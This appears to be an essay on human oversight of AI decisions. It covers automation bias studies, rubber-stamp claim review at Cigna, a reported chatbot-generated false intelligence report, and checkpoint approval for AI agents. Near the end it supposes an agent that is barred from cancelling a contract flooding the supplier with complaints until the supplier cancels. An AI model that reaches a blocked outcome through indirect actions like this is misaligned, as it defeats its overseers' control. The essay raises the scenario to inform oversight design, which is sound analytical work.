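Experience only partly protects people from following an AI system's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 19.8% right and the most experienced got 45.5%.

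A better system may make experienced people less useful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes an earlier study of recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". More experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but with a higher-quality one they did worse than inexperienced colleagues.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a system that discriminates. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. They received recommendations from either a generic system that discriminated or one designed to be fair.

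The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair system, their choices showed less gender bias but still reflected their own prejudices. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and more information about the system would not change that.

Some of them may have had no way to notice. A recommendation to reject one woman looks the same whether it was based on her qualifications or her gender, and a pattern of bias appears only across many applicants. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) therefore divides the oversight tasks in a hiring example. A manager decides whether the system is adequate for each applicant, a technician monitors results for whole groups, and compliance officers assess whether reported problems amount to unfairness.

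Earlier research on American courts found problems of both kinds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people assessed defendants awaiting trial with or without an algorithm's risk score. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. The score also tended to raise their risk estimates for black defendants and lower them for white ones. Judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but then drifted back to their old habits, which is a problem for oversight because someone who ignores a system corrects its mistakes only by accident.

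### Whether explanations help people say no

Bansal, Wu and colleagues compared AI advice with and without explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Participants judged the tone of reviews or answered law school admission test questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

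People did better on a different kind of task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people tried to solve mazes with an AI's help. In difficult mazes, people followed wrong advice less often if the AI highlighted its route, because checking a marked route for walls is much easier than solving the maze.

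The difference seems to be how easily a person can check the explanation. A loan officer who is told "she missed a payment in March" can look at a bank statement, which may show otherwise. "Her spending resembles that of people who default" could be just as faithful to the model, but the officer has nothing to look up, and the explanation may only make the score sound more convincing. This matters for Muller's condition, because a person could explain every decision a machine makes without being any better at spotting the wrong ones.

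In Shaw and Nave's experiments, a chatbot gave a rationale with every answer, and people often followed its wrong answers. Because every answer had a rationale, the experiments don't show whether people would have followed the wrong ones less often without it.

### Approval in name only

The health insurer Cigna provides a civilian example of how little a review can involve. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a Cigna program checked claims against a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for each diagnosis. If a claim did not match the list, a company doctor could sign the refusal without opening the patient's file. According to internal documents, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said that the process helped it pay doctors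 faster.

The program was easy to understand, since anyone with the list could explain that a test was not on it for a given diagnosis. A doctor also had the medical knowledge to disagree and the formal authority to approve the claim. But the doctor had too little time and did not use the patient's records, and so could hardly have noticed when a patient had an unusual reason for needing the test.

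Ben Green, who co-wrote the experiment on defendants, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can be worse than useless. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. The policies still give governments a reason to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, since a human will supposedly catch the errors. When something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame the employee who was supposed to be in charge.

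Green's argument goes further than Koulu's warning that oversight becomes harder to question once it is in the law. He thinks that requiring an officer to review each score could help a lender keep a model it would otherwise have had to withdraw. He would shift the burden to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and the public would have a chance to review this before the agency could go ahead.

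In a complex automated system, the nearest human, such as the employee overseeing it, may take the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on automation, calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes her 2019 paper on the idea.

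Elish's point limits how far the "strict moral answerability" of Baum, Kiener and colleagues can be extended, because that answerability rests on the user's opportunity to take precautions. A loan officer who has two minutes per file, and whose manager counts her overrides against her, has no comparable opportunity. It would be fairer to make the manager answer for these conditions.

### The report about the Chinese ship

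*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September 2026, revealed that the American military had nearly acted on a false report. The false report circulated that spring, during the war with Iran, and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that four sources told CNN the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had produced it with a chatbot. The chatbot had combined public information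 with intercepted communications and misidentified the ship's cargo. The analyst had then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.

All of this comes from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. Nobody has said publicly what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used. Three senators have asked inspectors general to investigate, but the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened, as Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes.

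Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, says the case appears to be a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible but goes beyond the evidence, since it is not known exactly how the analyst used the chatbot, as Keating also writes. The analyst may have accepted its answer without checking, or checked it against other information that was also misleading.

If CNN's account is right, human oversight failed when people circulated the report and planned an operation based on it, and succeeded when other people stopped the operation. The second use of AI probably made the error harder to catch, because a report in the usual format looks as if an analyst has done the usual work. Readers would have had more reason to doubt the report if its first line had said that a chatbot had identified the cargo.

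Organisational conditions may also have contributed to the mistake. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, some intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI puts analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, and that no single set of guidelines governs its use. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. There is no evidence that full staffing would have prevented this mistake.

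### What makes oversight work better

Rewards and feedback roughly doubled the rate at which people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers, so the experiments do not show that oversight always fails. An employer can provide both rewards and feedback to some extent, though feedback is harder to provide in lending. A loan officer eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, but not whether the people she refused would have repaid. A lender could find out by granting small loans to a random sample of them, at some cost.

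Independent evidence is perhaps the most useful thing an overseer can have. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and did not alert his superiors. Petrov later explained that the computer showed only a few missiles, whereas he expected a real attack to involve far more. He could compare the warning with that expectation, so he did not need to know why the computer was wrong.

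A loan officer can get a similar advantage by reading the file and writing down her own decision before she sees the score. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs with 199 people, including one that made people decide before seeing the AI's advice. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least. A lender that lets its officers choose their own software may therefore end up with a design that is less effective at reducing this reliance.

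Selective review can give overseers more time for each case. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) mentions "learning to defer", in which a system passes on the cases that a person is likely to handle better. The paper also raises the question of whether more than one person oversees each case. The experiment with bird pictures suggests why deferring could work, but a system can be confident and wrong. If a lender has confused an applicant with her sister, the data may look like an ordinary bad record, and the model may not pass the case on. The lender would still need to check a random sample of the confident refusals.

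Training matters too. The Straits Times column gives the example of airline pilots, who learn how their automation works and fails, and sometimes fly by hand to keep the skill. Pilots also practise handling failures in simulators. An equivalent for loan officers would be the test with deliberately wrong scores, repeated often enough that they expect to find errors.

Such tests work well for mistakes that nobody would dispute, such as a payment recorded against the wrong person. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) shows why they are harder to use for discrimination. A provider may measure fairness in hiring by a statistical standard, while discrimination under EU law depends more on context. If an overseer accepts a result that meets the provider's standard, it may be impossible to tell whether she trusted the machine too much or took a defensible view of what is fair. An employer whose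 overseers score well on planted errors might therefore still not know whether they would recognise discrimination.

### AI agents and approval at checkpoints

Most of this evidence is about people who receive one answer and accept or reject it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, finds that earlier studies mostly used artificial checking tasks. An agent takes a long series of actions, many of which make sense only given earlier ones, and it may finish before a person has understood the first few. Someone who spends ten minutes instructing an agent can get back a day's worth of work to review.

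The Straits Times column cites an eight-month study at an American technology company, in which generative AI greatly increased productivity but also brought "cognitive fatigue, burnout, and weakened decision-making". Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to sign off on changes that less senior colleagues make with AI. This puts competent people in charge, but reviewing changes leaves them less time for the programming that keeps them competent.

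Frameworks such as Singapore's recommend human approval only before high-stakes or irreversible actions. If the software enforces this rule and the agent cannot bypass it, a checkpoint can guarantee that no contract ends and no money leaves the company until a named person agrees. This is a real form of control that does not require anyone to understand how the agent works.

Requiring a person's approval at a checkpoint does not guarantee that she has a good reason to give it. If fifteen agents each stop for approval four times an hour, the one employee overseeing them gets a request every minute. If nearly all the requests are fine, she will probably get used to approving them. With fewer checkpoints she could look at each request properly, but the agents would do more without her. A series of small actions might then cause the damage the checkpoints were supposed to prevent. For example,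 an agent that isn't allowed to cancel a contract could send the supplier so many complaints that the supplier cancels it.

The content of the request also matters. If the agent that misread a renewal date has to show the clause itself when it asks to cancel the contract, the employee can notice the error in seconds without reconstructing the earlier steps. The company can also make some mistakes less harmful, for example by delaying cancellations by a week so that whoever uses the software has time to object.
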